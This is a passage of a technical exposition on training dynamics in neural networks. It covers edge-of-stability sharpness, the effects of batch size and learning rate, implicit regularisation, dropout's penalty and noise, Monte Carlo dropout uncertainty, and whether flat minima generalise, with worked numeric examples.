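A real network can keep training after its sharpness crosses the limit. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using the full data set at every step. With a very small learning rate, sharpness rose through almost the whole run, which they call progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, sharpness rose to 200, the limit for that rate, and the parameters then began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction, farther each time. After about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic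 bowl the loss would have kept growing, but here it came down again and continued to fall over the long run, with many small rises. Sharpness stayed at 200 or just above. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

To check that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they trained at η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut the rate to 2/300. Sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off at the new limit of 300. With momentum, sharpness levelled off at the momentum limit instead.

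The same behaviour appeared in eleven small image networks, a transformer trained on text, and standard image networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 data. Wide networks and easy tasks produce less sharpening, and with cross-entropy loss the sharpness usually drops late in training, when the network classifies its examples by a wide margin. Avoiding the edge can make training much longer. A VGG network trained with extremely small steps reached a sharpness of about 2,228, so staying stable throughout would require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training at η = 0.16, where the sharpness limit is 12.5, took 329 steps.

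So lowering the learning rate late in training reduces the temperature and also raises the curvature limit. A cut from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the limit from 20 to 200. Increasing the batch size tenfold instead reduces the temperature by the same factor but leaves the limit at 20.

### Why the jumps lower the curvature

Alexandru Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained in 2023 why training doesn't diverge. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) sets out this explanation and extends it to SGD.

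Let S be the sharpness and x the displacement along the sharpest direction. The displacement adds ½Sx² to the loss. S changes from place to place, so this extra loss has a slope in the other parameters too, equal to ½x² times the gradient of S. Descending that slope lowers the sharpness. Meanwhile, the ordinary gradient raises it at some rate α. If β is the squared length of the gradient of S, one step changes the two quantities as follows:

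S → S + η(α − ½βx²)

x → −(1 + η(S − 2/η))x

S rises while x is small. Once S passes 2/η, x grows with every jump. When ½βx² exceeds α, S starts to fall, and once S is below 2/η, the jumps shrink and the cycle begins again. Over a full cycle, the jumps cancel the sharpening when the average of x² is 2α/β.

Noise has a similar effect in the valley model of Yang, Tang and Tu, where bouncing between the walls pushes the parameters towards wider parts of the valley. At the edge of stability, overshooting causes the bouncing without any noise.

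Damian, Nichani and Lee also proved that, for a limited number of steps, training stays close to the path gradient descent would take if it were confined to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η. Their proof assumes that only one direction is near the limit. Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues also rise to about 2/η, so the proof best fits the early part of the regime.

In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and showed why training on it ends with sharpness just below 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) replaces the jumps with a continuous equation that reproduces both the loss spikes and the oscillating sharpness. None of this explains why sharpness rises in the first place, a question Cohen and colleagues left open.

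### The stochastic sharpness gap

With small batches the parameters still jump between the valley walls, but in more varied directions. In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) measured the loss along the line between consecutive positions of a VGG network. With full-batch training, after about 15 steps the loss had a minimum between each pair of positions, and consecutive gradients soon pointed in almost opposite directions. With batches of 100 there was still a minimum, but the gradients were less opposed, and after 40 steps the network was 1.7 from its starting point, compared with 1.4 for full-batch training. They concluded that the learning rate determines how high above the valley floor the parameters bounce, and the batch size determines how much they explore.

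Small batches also lower the sharpness at which training settles. Liao and colleagues repeated Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the same kind of network, 5,000 images and η = 0.01, but varied the batch size.

| Batch size | Sharpness at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 50 | 190.8 |
| 1,000 | 207.4 |
| 2,500 | 207.9 |
| 5,000 (full batch) | 207.8 |

The sharpness gap is how far the sharpness falls below its full-batch value. It is 17 at a batch size of 50 and has disappeared at 2,500.

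The bowl formula for the stationary variance explains the gap. Let σ² be the variance of the batch gradient along the sharpest direction. In a bowl of curvature h, the variance of x is ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). If h lies a small distance g below 2/η, this is approximately ησ²/(2g). The jumps cancel progressive sharpening only if the variance equals 2α/β, which gives

g = ηβσ²/(4α).

Without noise, jumps of that size can persist only at the limit. Noise keeps x moving at lower curvature, so the balance occurs earlier.

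Since σ² falls as 1/B, the gap should too, but the measured gap fell as B^−1.27. Part of the difference comes from drawing batches without replacement from only 5,000 images, which makes the noise fall as about B^−1.07 over the batch sizes tested.

The formula predicts the effect of the learning rate less well. If α, β and σ² stayed the same, quadrupling η would quadruple the gap. At a batch size of 200, the gap instead roughly halved, from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02. Liao and colleagues attribute this to α and β, which change because training settles at a different sharpness. As a share of the limit 2/η, the gap grew from 1.1 to 2.3 per cent. η/B alone doesn't determine the gap by either measure.

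They also couldn't check the predicted size of the gap, because the formula needs α on the smooth path between the jumps, and their measurements at the jumping parameters were often negative. Their results are therefore good evidence for the effect of batch size but only weak evidence for the full formula.

The reduction in sharpness from small batches varies greatly between networks. In a small convolutional network, sharpness was 202 with the full batch and 131 at a batch size of 50, a reduction of 35 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the first network. With cross-entropy loss, the same convolutional network never reached the edge of stability. Its sharpness peaked at around 95 and fell to about 15 at every batch size, including the full batch.

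### The penalty in finite steps

The learning rate also affects training well below the edge. Imagine an optimiser that follows the slope continuously instead of in steps. Over a time η, it moves by

−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L,

where the second term appears because the gradient changes along the way. An ordinary gradient step moves by −η∇L only. For continuous descent to land where the step lands, the loss needs an extra term whose slope is (η/2)H∇L. That term is

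(η/4)‖∇L‖²,

a quarter of the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived this penalty. Nobody adds it to the loss, but training with finite steps behaves approximately as if it were there.

In a bowl with ηh = 0.1, a gradient step multiplies the displacement by 0.9. Continuous descent multiplies it by 0.9048 without the penalty and by 0.9003 with it. The correction fails for large steps. At ηh = 1, the gradient step reaches the minimum exactly, while continuous descent with the penalty still has 22 per cent of the distance to go. When ηh is above 1, each gradient step overshoots the minimum, which continuous descent can't do. The penalty therefore doesn't describe what happens at the edge of stability, where ηh = 2.

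The gradient is zero at every minimum, so the penalty doesn't move minima or help training escape from them, as Barrett and Dherin note. The penalty matters when the minima form a continuous curve and the path determines where on the curve training ends. Their example model predicts a·b·x, with parameters a and b. For x = 1 and a target of 2, every pair with ab = 2 is a minimum, and the curvature there is a² + b².

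Suppose training starts at a = 4 and b = 1. Continuous descent keeps a² − b² at 15 and ends at a curvature of 15.5. Discrete gradient descent instead multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r² at each step, where r is the current prediction error. With η = 0.1, a² − b² shrinks to 14.1 by the end of training, and the final curvature is 14.7. Larger errors or a larger learning rate would shrink a² − b² more.

Barrett and Dherin trained networks of different sizes on handwritten digits with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Higher rates led to smaller gradients relative to the loss, a flatter loss around the solution and higher test accuracy. Because the learning rate has many other effects, they also added the penalty to the loss explicitly. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12 per cent, so the penalty can help by itself, but the experiment doesn't measure how much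 of the usual benefit of a high learning rate comes from it.

With batches, the penalty acquires a second part. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied SGD that uses each example once per epoch. Averaged over the possible orders of the batches, it follows continuous descent on

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4) × (mean squared distance between the batch gradients and ∇L).

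For small batches, the last term is about η/(4B) times the trace of C. The thermal excess loss in a bowl has the same expression, but it comes from the spread of the parameters around a minimum, whereas this term changes the average path of training. The learning rate appears once by itself and once in the ratio η/B.

The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of updates per epoch is small. With 50,000 examples, batches of 128 and η = 0.1, it is about 39. The authors acknowledge that the approximation is extreme and that neglected terms may matter at practical learning rates. In their experiments, adding the penalty explicitly improved test accuracy at small learning rates, which is more reassuring.

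According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), Adam's correction instead involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and it typically works against reducing that sum.

### Lower sharpness with larger weights

In the model a·b·x, the flattest minimum also has the smallest weights, because a² + b² measures both sharpness and weight size. In many networks, flatness and small weights conflict. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the full batch from identical starting points to the same training loss, changing only the learning rate.

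Each network had a critical learning rate of about 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness it reached under continuous descent. Below this rate, changing the learning rate hardly affected the final sharpness or the size of the weights. Above it, increasing the learning rate η reduced the sharpness roughly as 2/η and made the weights larger. The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and with several measures of weight size.

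The smallest weights never gave the lowest test error. In some settings, such as 5,000 handwritten digits with squared-error loss, test error followed a U shape, with its minimum at an intermediate learning rate. Test error on CIFAR-10 with squared-error loss did not follow this shape.

The conflict also appears in a small network that Matveev and colleagues trained on one example. The network predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂ and the example is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, with a target of 3. Many choices of weights fit this example exactly. Starting from tiny weights, a small learning rate leads to the fit with the smallest weights, which uses only x₂. A larger learning rate η rules out fits with curvature above 2/η. The table gives the mean squared error on new inputs with variance 1, assuming that training settles exactly at this limit.

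| Learning rate | w₁² and w₂² | Sum of squared weights | Curvature | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.083 | 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 2 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 1.25 |
| 0.167 | 3 and 0 | 3 | 12 | 5 |

The flattest of the four solutions is the worst, and the smallest is not the best. In their version of this model, Matveev and colleagues found that training often diverges before it gets near the flattest solution. This may be why the test error of real networks doesn't always rise again at high learning rates.

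### Separating the two effects

Raising the learning rate at a fixed batch size changes both the temperature and the curvature limit, so it can't show which one caused a result. Varying the batch size as well separates their effects.

| Run | η | B | η/B | Limit 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.01 | 50 | 0.0002 | 200 |
| Higher η, same ratio | 0.04 | 200 | 0.0002 | 50 |
| Larger B, same η | 0.01 | 200 | 0.00005 | 200 |
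| Higher η only | 0.04 | 50 | 0.0008 | 50 |

The first two runs have the same ratio η/B, so that ratio can't explain a difference between them. Likewise, the limit 2/η can't explain a difference between the first and third runs, which share a learning rate. The first comparison isn't perfectly clean, because quadrupling both η and B also doubles the one-step blur and leaves a quarter as many updates per epoch.

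Momentum allows a check at a fixed batch size and number of updates. Plain SGD with η = 0.04 has the same temperature as SGD with η = 0.01 and m = 0.75, but the curvature limit is 50 for the first and 350 for the second. For other optimisers, a constant η/B may not keep the noise effect constant. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Deng and Pang, 2026) studies an optimiser that computes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. The paper's upper bound on the sharpness of this optimiser's stable minima grows as the cube root of B/η², so quadrupling both η and B lowers the bound by 37 per cent.

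The most direct control is a series of full-batch runs at different learning rates, because gradient noise cannot cause any effect seen there. Measuring the sharpness in these runs also helps. If it stays far below 2/η, as in the convolutional network with cross-entropy loss, the stability limit does not determine the final curvature.

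## Dropout as a penalty and as noise

Full-batch training with dropout is still random because each step zeroes a new set of units. Averaged over all possible sets, the loss with dropout equals the original loss plus a penalty. Each step's gradient differs randomly from the gradient of this average loss, and that difference is gradient noise. Lowering the learning rate weakens the noise but does not change the penalty, so a temperature can describe only part of what dropout does.

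### The average over masks

Dropout multiplies each unit by a random number, either 0 or 1/(1−q), and the set of these multipliers is called a mask. Each multiplier has mean 1 and variance q/(1−q), which is 0.11 at q = 0.1 and 1 at q = 0.5.

Suppose that the network has one output and that dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, whose units feed that output. Each unit contributes its own output times its outgoing weight, and the network adds up these contributions. A mask multiplies every contribution by an independent random number. The mean of the network's output stays the same, while its variance becomes q/(1−q) times the sum of the squared contributions. If the loss is half the squared error, a random output costs half its variance on top of the loss at its mean. Averaged over masks, the training loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus

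q/(2(1−q)) × (sum of squared contributions, averaged over the training examples).

In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) proved this formula for networks of any depth. It is exact at every dropout rate.

For example, suppose the target is 1 and two units contribute either (1, 0) or (½, ½). Both networks fit the target exactly. At q = 0.5, a mask either doubles or zeroes each contribution. The first network then outputs 0 or 2, so it always misses by 1 and its average loss is 0.5. The second outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 under the four equally likely masks, so its average loss is 0.25.

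| Contributions | Penalty at q = 0.1 | Penalty at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| ½ and ½ | 0.028 | 0.25 |
| 100 units with 0.01 each | 0.00056 | 0.005 |

So the penalty favours networks in which many units share the output. It also pulls the output towards zero. If K units contribute equally, the penalised loss is lowest when the output is K/(K + q/(1−q)) instead of 1. At q = 0.5, that output is 0.5 for a single unit, 0.67 for two and 0.99 for a hundred.

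Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing its outgoing weights, so averaging the loss over dropout masks smooths it over the weights. At dropout rate q, the width of the smoothing is √(q/(1−q)) times the size of each weight, which is a third of the weight at q = 0.1 and equal to it at q = 0.5. Unlike the width of the smoothing from one SGD step, this width doesn't depend on the learning rate.

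Because dropout's noise scales with the weights, some weight changes alter the curvature of the loss without changing the penalty. For example, the network a · max(0, b·x) has the same dropout penalty at a = b = 1 as at a = 10, b = 0.1, where the loss is much sharper.

### Curvature and rare features in linear models

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the penalty for models without hidden layers, where dropout zeroes the input features. Let βⱼ be the weight of feature j and Hⱼⱼ the curvature of the loss along that weight. The penalty is

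q/(2(1−q)) × (sum of Hⱼⱼβⱼ² over the features).

This is exact for linear regression, where Hⱼⱼ is the average squared value of feature j. Dropout then acts like an ordinary penalty on squared weights applied after rescaling all the features to the same size.

For logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of one of two classes, the formula is an approximation. According to Wager and colleagues, it is generally very accurate, but slightly overstates the penalty near p = 0.5 and understates it for very confident predictions. The curvature Hⱼⱼ is the average over examples of p(1−p) times the squared feature value. An example therefore adds nothing to the penalty on a weight if that weight's feature is absent, and little if the model is confident.

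If a word occurs in 4 per cent of documents and the model gives those documents a probability of 0.95, the dropout penalty on its weight β is 0.00095β² at q = 0.5. For a word that occurs in every document, with predictions near 0.5, the penalty on the same weight is 0.125β², or about 130 times as large. An ordinary weight penalty is the same for both words.

Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation where 50 rare features carried all the signal and 1,000 other features carried none. With 75 training examples, and averaged over 100 runs, dropout correctly classified 73 per cent of the test examples that contained a rare feature, compared with 66 per cent for the ordinary weight penalty. Over all test examples, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent. The advantage is limited to rare features that appear together with others favouring the same class, because the model can then make a confident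 prediction.

In these models the penalty doesn't depend on the labels, so unlabelled data can help estimate it. On IMDB film reviews, with single words as features, 50,000 unlabelled reviews raised test accuracy from 87.8 to 89.5 per cent. Wager and colleagues used the approximate penalty instead of random masks in this experiment, so the gain came without any mask noise.

### The noise that remains

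Standard dropout draws a separate mask for each example in the batch. The gradient of one example then varies for two reasons. Let C_data be the covariance, across examples, of the gradient averaged over masks. Let C_mask be the covariance, across masks, of a single example's gradient, averaged over the examples. If the examples and masks are independent, the gradient noise has covariance

(C_data + C_mask)/B.

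The data noise and the mask noise both fall as the batch grows, but only the data noise vanishes when the batch is the whole training set. With N training examples, each with its own mask, the masks still add noise of covariance C_mask/N at full batch. If all the examples in a step share one mask, the mask noise doesn't average out across the batch, so it generally remains at any batch size.

The apartment model shows how dropout's penalty and noise respond to the learning rate. The model can be treated as one unit whose output is always 1 and whose weight is w. During training, dropout with rate q makes the prediction either 0 or w/(1−q). The penalty moves the minimum from w = 3 to w = 3(1−q) and raises the curvature from 1 to 1/(1−q). At the new minimum, the gradient noise variance per example is the sum of 1 from the data and q/(1−q) from the masks. The table uses a batch size of one.

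| Dropout rate q | Average position of w | Noise variance from data | Noise variance from masks | T at η = 0.1 | T at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 0.00056 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Dividing the learning rate by 100 divides the temperature by 100 but doesn't move the parameter's average position. Dropout changes both, so it isn't interchangeable with the other two settings. At η = 0.1, raising q from 0 to 0.5 doubles the temperature from 0.05 to 0.1. Halving the learning rate brings it back to 0.05, but the parameter still fluctuates around 1.5 instead of 3. The shift is this large because the example has a single unit. If a hundred units shared the prediction, dropout would lower it by only about 1 per cent.

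### What survives at small learning rates

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm*, made the same point for networks with one hidden layer and squared-error loss. They considered full-batch training in which all examples share one mask per step, and proved that it approximately follows

dθ = −∇L_drop dt + √η Σ^½ dW,

where L_drop is the loss including the penalty, and Σ is the covariance of the mask noise. The equation has the same form as the one for SGD, but as η goes to zero it leaves descent on L_drop instead of descent on the ordinary loss. A more accurate version of the equation also contains the finite-step penalty on the squared gradient, this time for L_drop.

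The difference persists after the network has fitted its data. In the example with two contributions, every pair that adds up to 1 fits perfectly, and the penalty moves the pair from (1, 0) towards (½, ½). If the contributions are themselves the trainable weights, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of e about every 90 updates when η = 0.1 and q = 0.1. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates needed.

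Shalova and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for small learning and dropout rates. Dropout moves the parameters along the valley floor in roughly 1/(ησ²) updates, where σ² is the multiplier variance q/(1−q). In the limit, this motion has no random part and descends the penalty, so a temperature isn't needed to explain it.

### Separating the two parts in language models

In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) weakened the mask noise without changing the penalty. At each step they ran every example through the network with k independent masks and averaged the losses. Averaging doesn't change the expected loss, but it divides the covariance of the mask noise by k. If only the penalty mattered, k would not affect performance.

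They trained LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time, on two small text datasets, Penn Treebank (about 890,000 tokens) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million). On both, validation performance got sharply worse as k increased, although even with 32 masks the models overfitted less than a model without dropout.

Wei and colleagues then added the missing noise back. The difference between one example's gradients under two fresh masks has a mean of zero and twice the covariance of the mask noise. Multiplying this difference by √(½(1 − 1/k)) and adding it to the averaged gradient restores the original covariance. With k = 4, this brought performance back to that of ordinary dropout. The expected loss was the same in all these runs, so this is strong evidence that the noise itself helped.

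They also replaced dropout entirely with an approximation of its penalty. For deep networks with dropout in several layers, they derived this approximation by expanding the loss in the size of the disturbance that the masks cause. Each hidden unit adds its squared output times the squared sensitivity of the network's predictions to that unit, with each prediction weighted by the curvature of the loss with respect to it. For cross-entropy, this weighting emphasises words that the model considers plausible but uncertain.

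The table gives their Penn Treebank results as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 74 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 74 equally likely tokens.

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| Ordinary weight penalty | 112.0 |
| Approximate dropout penalty, no added noise | 84.5 |
| Approximate dropout penalty with added noise | 73.0 |
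| Dropout | 73.8 |

The penalty accounts for roughly 70 per cent of dropout's improvement in loss (the logarithm of perplexity), and the noise accounts for the rest. The weighting by loss curvature is essential. When Wei and colleagues gave every predicted word the same weight, the best perplexity was 108.8, hardly better than with the ordinary weight penalty.

With more data, dropout still helped, but its noise no longer did. They trained Transformer-XL, a larger language model, on WikiText-103, which has 103 million tokens. Its perplexity was 29.5 without regularisation, 24.1 with the penalty alone, and 23.4, 23.1 and 23.1 with one, two and four dropout masks per example. On a fifth of the data, the perplexity with one, two and four masks was 46.1, 46.1 and 47.4.

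These experiments kept the batch size fixed, so they don't show whether a smaller batch, which would increase the noise from sampling data, could have made up for the missing mask noise. If the two kinds of noise were interchangeable, one temperature could describe both.

### Training on the penalty alone

Zhang and Xu tested the exact penalty on image classification. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, using the full batch and a learning rate of 0.005. Test accuracy was over 88 per cent with dropout and 79 per cent with neither dropout nor the penalty. Adding the penalty to the loss instead of using dropout gave nearly the same accuracy as dropout at each dropout rate they tried. The ordinary loss and the penalty also ended at almost the same values whether they trained with dropout or with the penalty.

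The match confirms the formula, but the experiment was unlikely to show a benefit from noise, because a small learning rate and a separate mask for each of 1,000 examples leave very little mask noise. Zhang and Xu also tried a learning rate of 0.05, ten times higher, and the penalty again reproduced almost all of dropout's benefit. The finite-step penalty on the squared gradient improved accuracy only slightly. The result on WikiText-103 was similar, but on Penn Treebank the noise contributed substantially.

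The penalty also changes what the units learn. Suppose that the targets for two training examples are 1 and 2. One unit could respond only to the first example, with contributions (1, 0), and another only to the second, with contributions (0, 2). At q = 0.5 the penalty is then 1.25. If both units instead contribute (½, 1), the sum is the same and the penalty is 0.625. Any part of a unit's response that other units cancel adds to the penalty without improving the fit. For a given fit, the penalty is smallest when the units respond in the same way, so their incoming weights point in the same direction.

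Zhang and Xu observed this clustering in a network with 1,000 hidden units that learned a simple curve. They chose initial weights whose directions barely change in ordinary training. With q = 0.1, the weights gathered around a few directions, and the fitted curve oscillated much less between the data points than it did without dropout. Training in batches of two without dropout produced no significant clustering, so not every kind of noise has this effect.

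In another run, they trained the network for 200,000 steps without dropout, until its loss was small. They then either switched dropout on or added the penalty to the loss. In both cases the network moved from its solution to one with clustered weights, so the penalty is enough to cause the change.

Clustered units act like a single unit, so the network behaves like a smaller one. To test whether this helps on new data, Zhang and Xu generated training examples from a network with two hidden units and six parameters. Given more than six examples, a network with 1,000 hidden units learned the function well with dropout and badly without it. The penalty doesn't always force the weights together, for instance when there is only one training example.

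Dropout also led to flatter minima. Zhang and Xu measured how fast the ordinary loss rose when they moved the trained parameters in a random direction, scaled to the size of the weights. In all four comparisons below, the loss rose more slowly around the minimum found with dropout.

| Network | Training data | Test accuracy with dropout | Test accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | MNIST digits | 98.7% | 98.1% |
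| VGG-9 | 2,048 CIFAR-10 photographs | 60.6% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 54.7% | 34.1% |
| Transformer | 2,048 sentence pairs for translation | 49.3% | 34.7% |

The last three runs used the full batch, which removes minibatch noise. Networks that already benefit from small batches might gain less from dropout than these figures suggest.

Part of the flattening follows from the dropout penalty. Zhang and Xu proved that the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues starts to fall when descent on the penalised loss begins, for a network with one hidden layer that fits its training data perfectly and whose weights would still move under the penalty. In their experiments on the 1,000 digits, the dropout penalty also produced flatter minima than the finite-step penalty did. So a flat minimum found after training with dropout does not prove that noise drove the network there.

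### Mask noise and curvature

Minibatch noise is stronger in steep directions, which pushes parameters out of sharp valleys. Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021), in *Dropout in training neural networks*, checked whether dropout noise is also stronger in steep directions. They trained with the full batch, so all the randomness came from the dropout masks. When the loss was small, they froze the parameters and computed 3,000 gradients with different masks. They took the directions in which these gradients varied most as the main axes of the noise, and measured how far the parameters could move along each axis before the loss doubled.

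The distance was shorter in directions where the noise was stronger, and the relation roughly followed a power law. It appeared in a fully connected network on 10,000 digits, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a transformer that translated English into German. Noise measured along the Hessian's eigenvectors was also stronger where the curvature was higher.

They also compared mask noise with artificial noise of the same total variance spread evenly over all directions. Throughout training, the mask noise was much more concentrated in steep directions, at every learning rate and dropout rate they tried. For this test they trained a network without dropout and applied masks only to measure the noise, so the result shows how mask noise relates to the landscape at the positions that plain gradient descent visits. To keep the computation manageable, they measured only part of each network, such as the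 2,500 weights between two hidden layers.

Their theory explains the alignment, assuming squared-error loss, dropout on the last hidden layer, piecewise linear units and an average gradient close to zero. Under these conditions, the Hessian and the noise covariance are approximately sums of the same matrices, except that the covariance weights each example's matrices by that example's loss. If the examples have similar losses, the two sums are nearly proportional.

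Some of those weights use the loss with dropout active, which stays positive even when the full network fits every example. For example, the full network with contributions (½, ½) gives the correct output, but at q = 0.5 half of the masks produce an error of 1. Minibatch noise alone would vanish at this point. Mask noise can therefore keep perturbing the network's parameters at the bottom of a loss valley, although it weakens as more units share the output.

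The noise structure makes it plausible that mask noise helps find flat minima, as minibatch noise can. These measurements don't establish how much it helps, because the penalty also flattens the minimum. A direct test would average over several masks, as Wei and colleagues did, and compare the flatness of the resulting minima.

### The Bayesian reading

Dropout can also be interpreted as sampling weights from a probability distribution. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) consider the matrices produced by randomly zeroing columns of a fixed trained weight matrix. They show that training with dropout and weight decay brings the distribution of these matrices as close as it can to the Bayesian posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

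This result relies on several conditions:

- Dropout acts before every weight layer.
- Weight decay represents the prior. For a fixed prior and a fixed level of noise in the data, the weight decay coefficient must be inversely proportional to the number of training examples.
- The approximating distribution can contain only the trained weights with random columns set to zero, at a dropout rate chosen in advance. Training finds the best approximation within this family, which may still be far from the posterior.

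Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, runs each input through the network many times and averages the predictions. The spread of the predictions, plus a constant for noise in the data, estimates the model's uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to predict values far beyond the data. Ordinary dropout gave an implausible value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also gave an implausible value, but the wide spread of its predictions indicated that the value was uncertain.

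Random dropout masks produce a spread of predictions even when the parameters are fixed. The stationary distribution of training is a different distribution, and its spread shrinks to zero as the learning rate does. A dropout rate that gives useful uncertainty estimates therefore doesn't imply a particular training temperature.

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that the dropout distribution stays the same if someone duplicates the whole training set. In the apartment model with q = 0.1, the prediction is 0 for a tenth of the masks and 3 for the others, so its standard deviation is 0.9 after a thousand sales and after a million. The uncertainty about the average price should be about 0.03 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. The paper calls its result "somewhat contrived", but the weakness is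 real, because a fixed dropout rate isn't adjusted for the amount of data.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared Monte Carlo dropout with two Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a network with randomly sampled weights. They fitted simple curves with all three, using 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle of the data. The uncertainty of the Bayesian methods increased in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. With dropout at a rate of 0.15, the uncertainty was nearly constant everywhere. A two-dimensional problem with a hole in the data gave the same pattern.

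The problems were small, and Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are necessary before anyone rejects the method entirely. They got a more realistic result by combining dropout networks started from different random parameters, which agreed near the data and disagreed in the gap. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a general reason for this. Much of the uncertainty lies in the differences between solutions in separate valleys of the loss, but common approximations of this type stay close to one solution, and masks applied to a single trained network don't reach the other valleys.

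## Whether flatter minima generalise better

Small batches, high learning rates and dropout can all lead training to flatter minima, but this is useful only if networks at flatter minima predict new data better. There are good theoretical reasons to expect that they do. One objection is that the curvature around a network's parameters can change a million-fold while its predictions stay the same. In several recent experiments, the sharper networks also did better.

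### A minimum in a slightly different place

The training loss and the held-out loss are computed on different examples, so their minima rarely coincide. Suppose the held-out loss has a minimum at a distance δ from the training minimum, with curvature h. A network at the training minimum then has a held-out loss ½hδ² above that minimum. In the apartment model, if the apartments sold the following month cost 310,000 euros on average, the held-out minimum is at w = 3.1 while the trained parameter is at 3. With a curvature of 1, this shift of 0.1 raises the held-out loss by 0.005. With a curvature of 100, it would raise the loss by 0.5.

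Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru derived the corresponding formula for many parameters in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* (2021). In this formula, only the curvature along the line between the two minima matters. Nobody knows the direction of that line during training, so they recommend low curvature in every direction.

They tested the formula on VGG16 and ResNet-10, trained on CIFAR-10 at a range of temperatures η/B. They then continued training each network at a very low temperature, once on the training images and once on the test images, to find a pair of neighbouring minima. The test loss at the training minimum was close to the test loss at the test minimum plus ½hδ², where h is the curvature along the line between the minima and δ is the distance between them. The ½hδ² term was the larger of the two. In both networks, higher temperatures led to lower curvature along the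 line and a smaller ½hδ².

The simple argument assumes the same shift for sharp and flat minima, but the shift can depend on curvature. If the slopes of the training and held-out losses differ by g at the training minimum, the held-out minimum is g/h away, where h is the curvature, and the excess held-out loss is g²/(2h). With g = 0.1, the excess loss is 0.005 at a curvature of 1 and only 0.00005 at a curvature of 100, so the sharper minimum is better. Flatness helps only if the shift shrinks more slowly than 1/√h as the curvature rises. The experimental results of Bradley and colleagues favour flatness. As the curvature fell, the shift grew in VGG16 and shrank in ResNet-10, but the excess loss fell in both.

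In their calculation for a loss with two valleys, some noise lowers the expected test loss if the deeper valley is also the sharper one, because it moves probability to the flatter valley. If the deeper valley is also the flatter one, noise only raises the expected test loss.

### A guarantee for perturbed parameters

PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of results from learning theory, limit how much worse a randomly perturbed network can do on new data than on its training data. They involve two probability distributions over the parameters. P must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, and is often a bell curve around the initial parameters. Q can depend on the data, and is often a bell curve around the trained parameters. For a loss between 0 and 1, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, state the bound as

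mean held-out loss under Q ≤ mean training loss under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/p)) / (2N)).

Here N is the number of training examples, p is the probability that the bound fails, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. Other versions of the bound add a small logarithmic term.

The bound is tight when Q is wide, and therefore similar to P, but still has a low training loss. A flat minimum allows both. Suppose that a network has 1,000 parameters and 50,000 training examples, that P has a width of 1 in every direction, and that the perturbation may raise the training loss by 0.05 in total. If the curvature is 1 in every direction, Q can have a width of 0.01, and the square root is about 0.20. If the curvature is 100, the width must be 0.001, and the square root is about 0.25. (Both figures leave out log(1/p) and the distance between the initial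 and trained parameters.)

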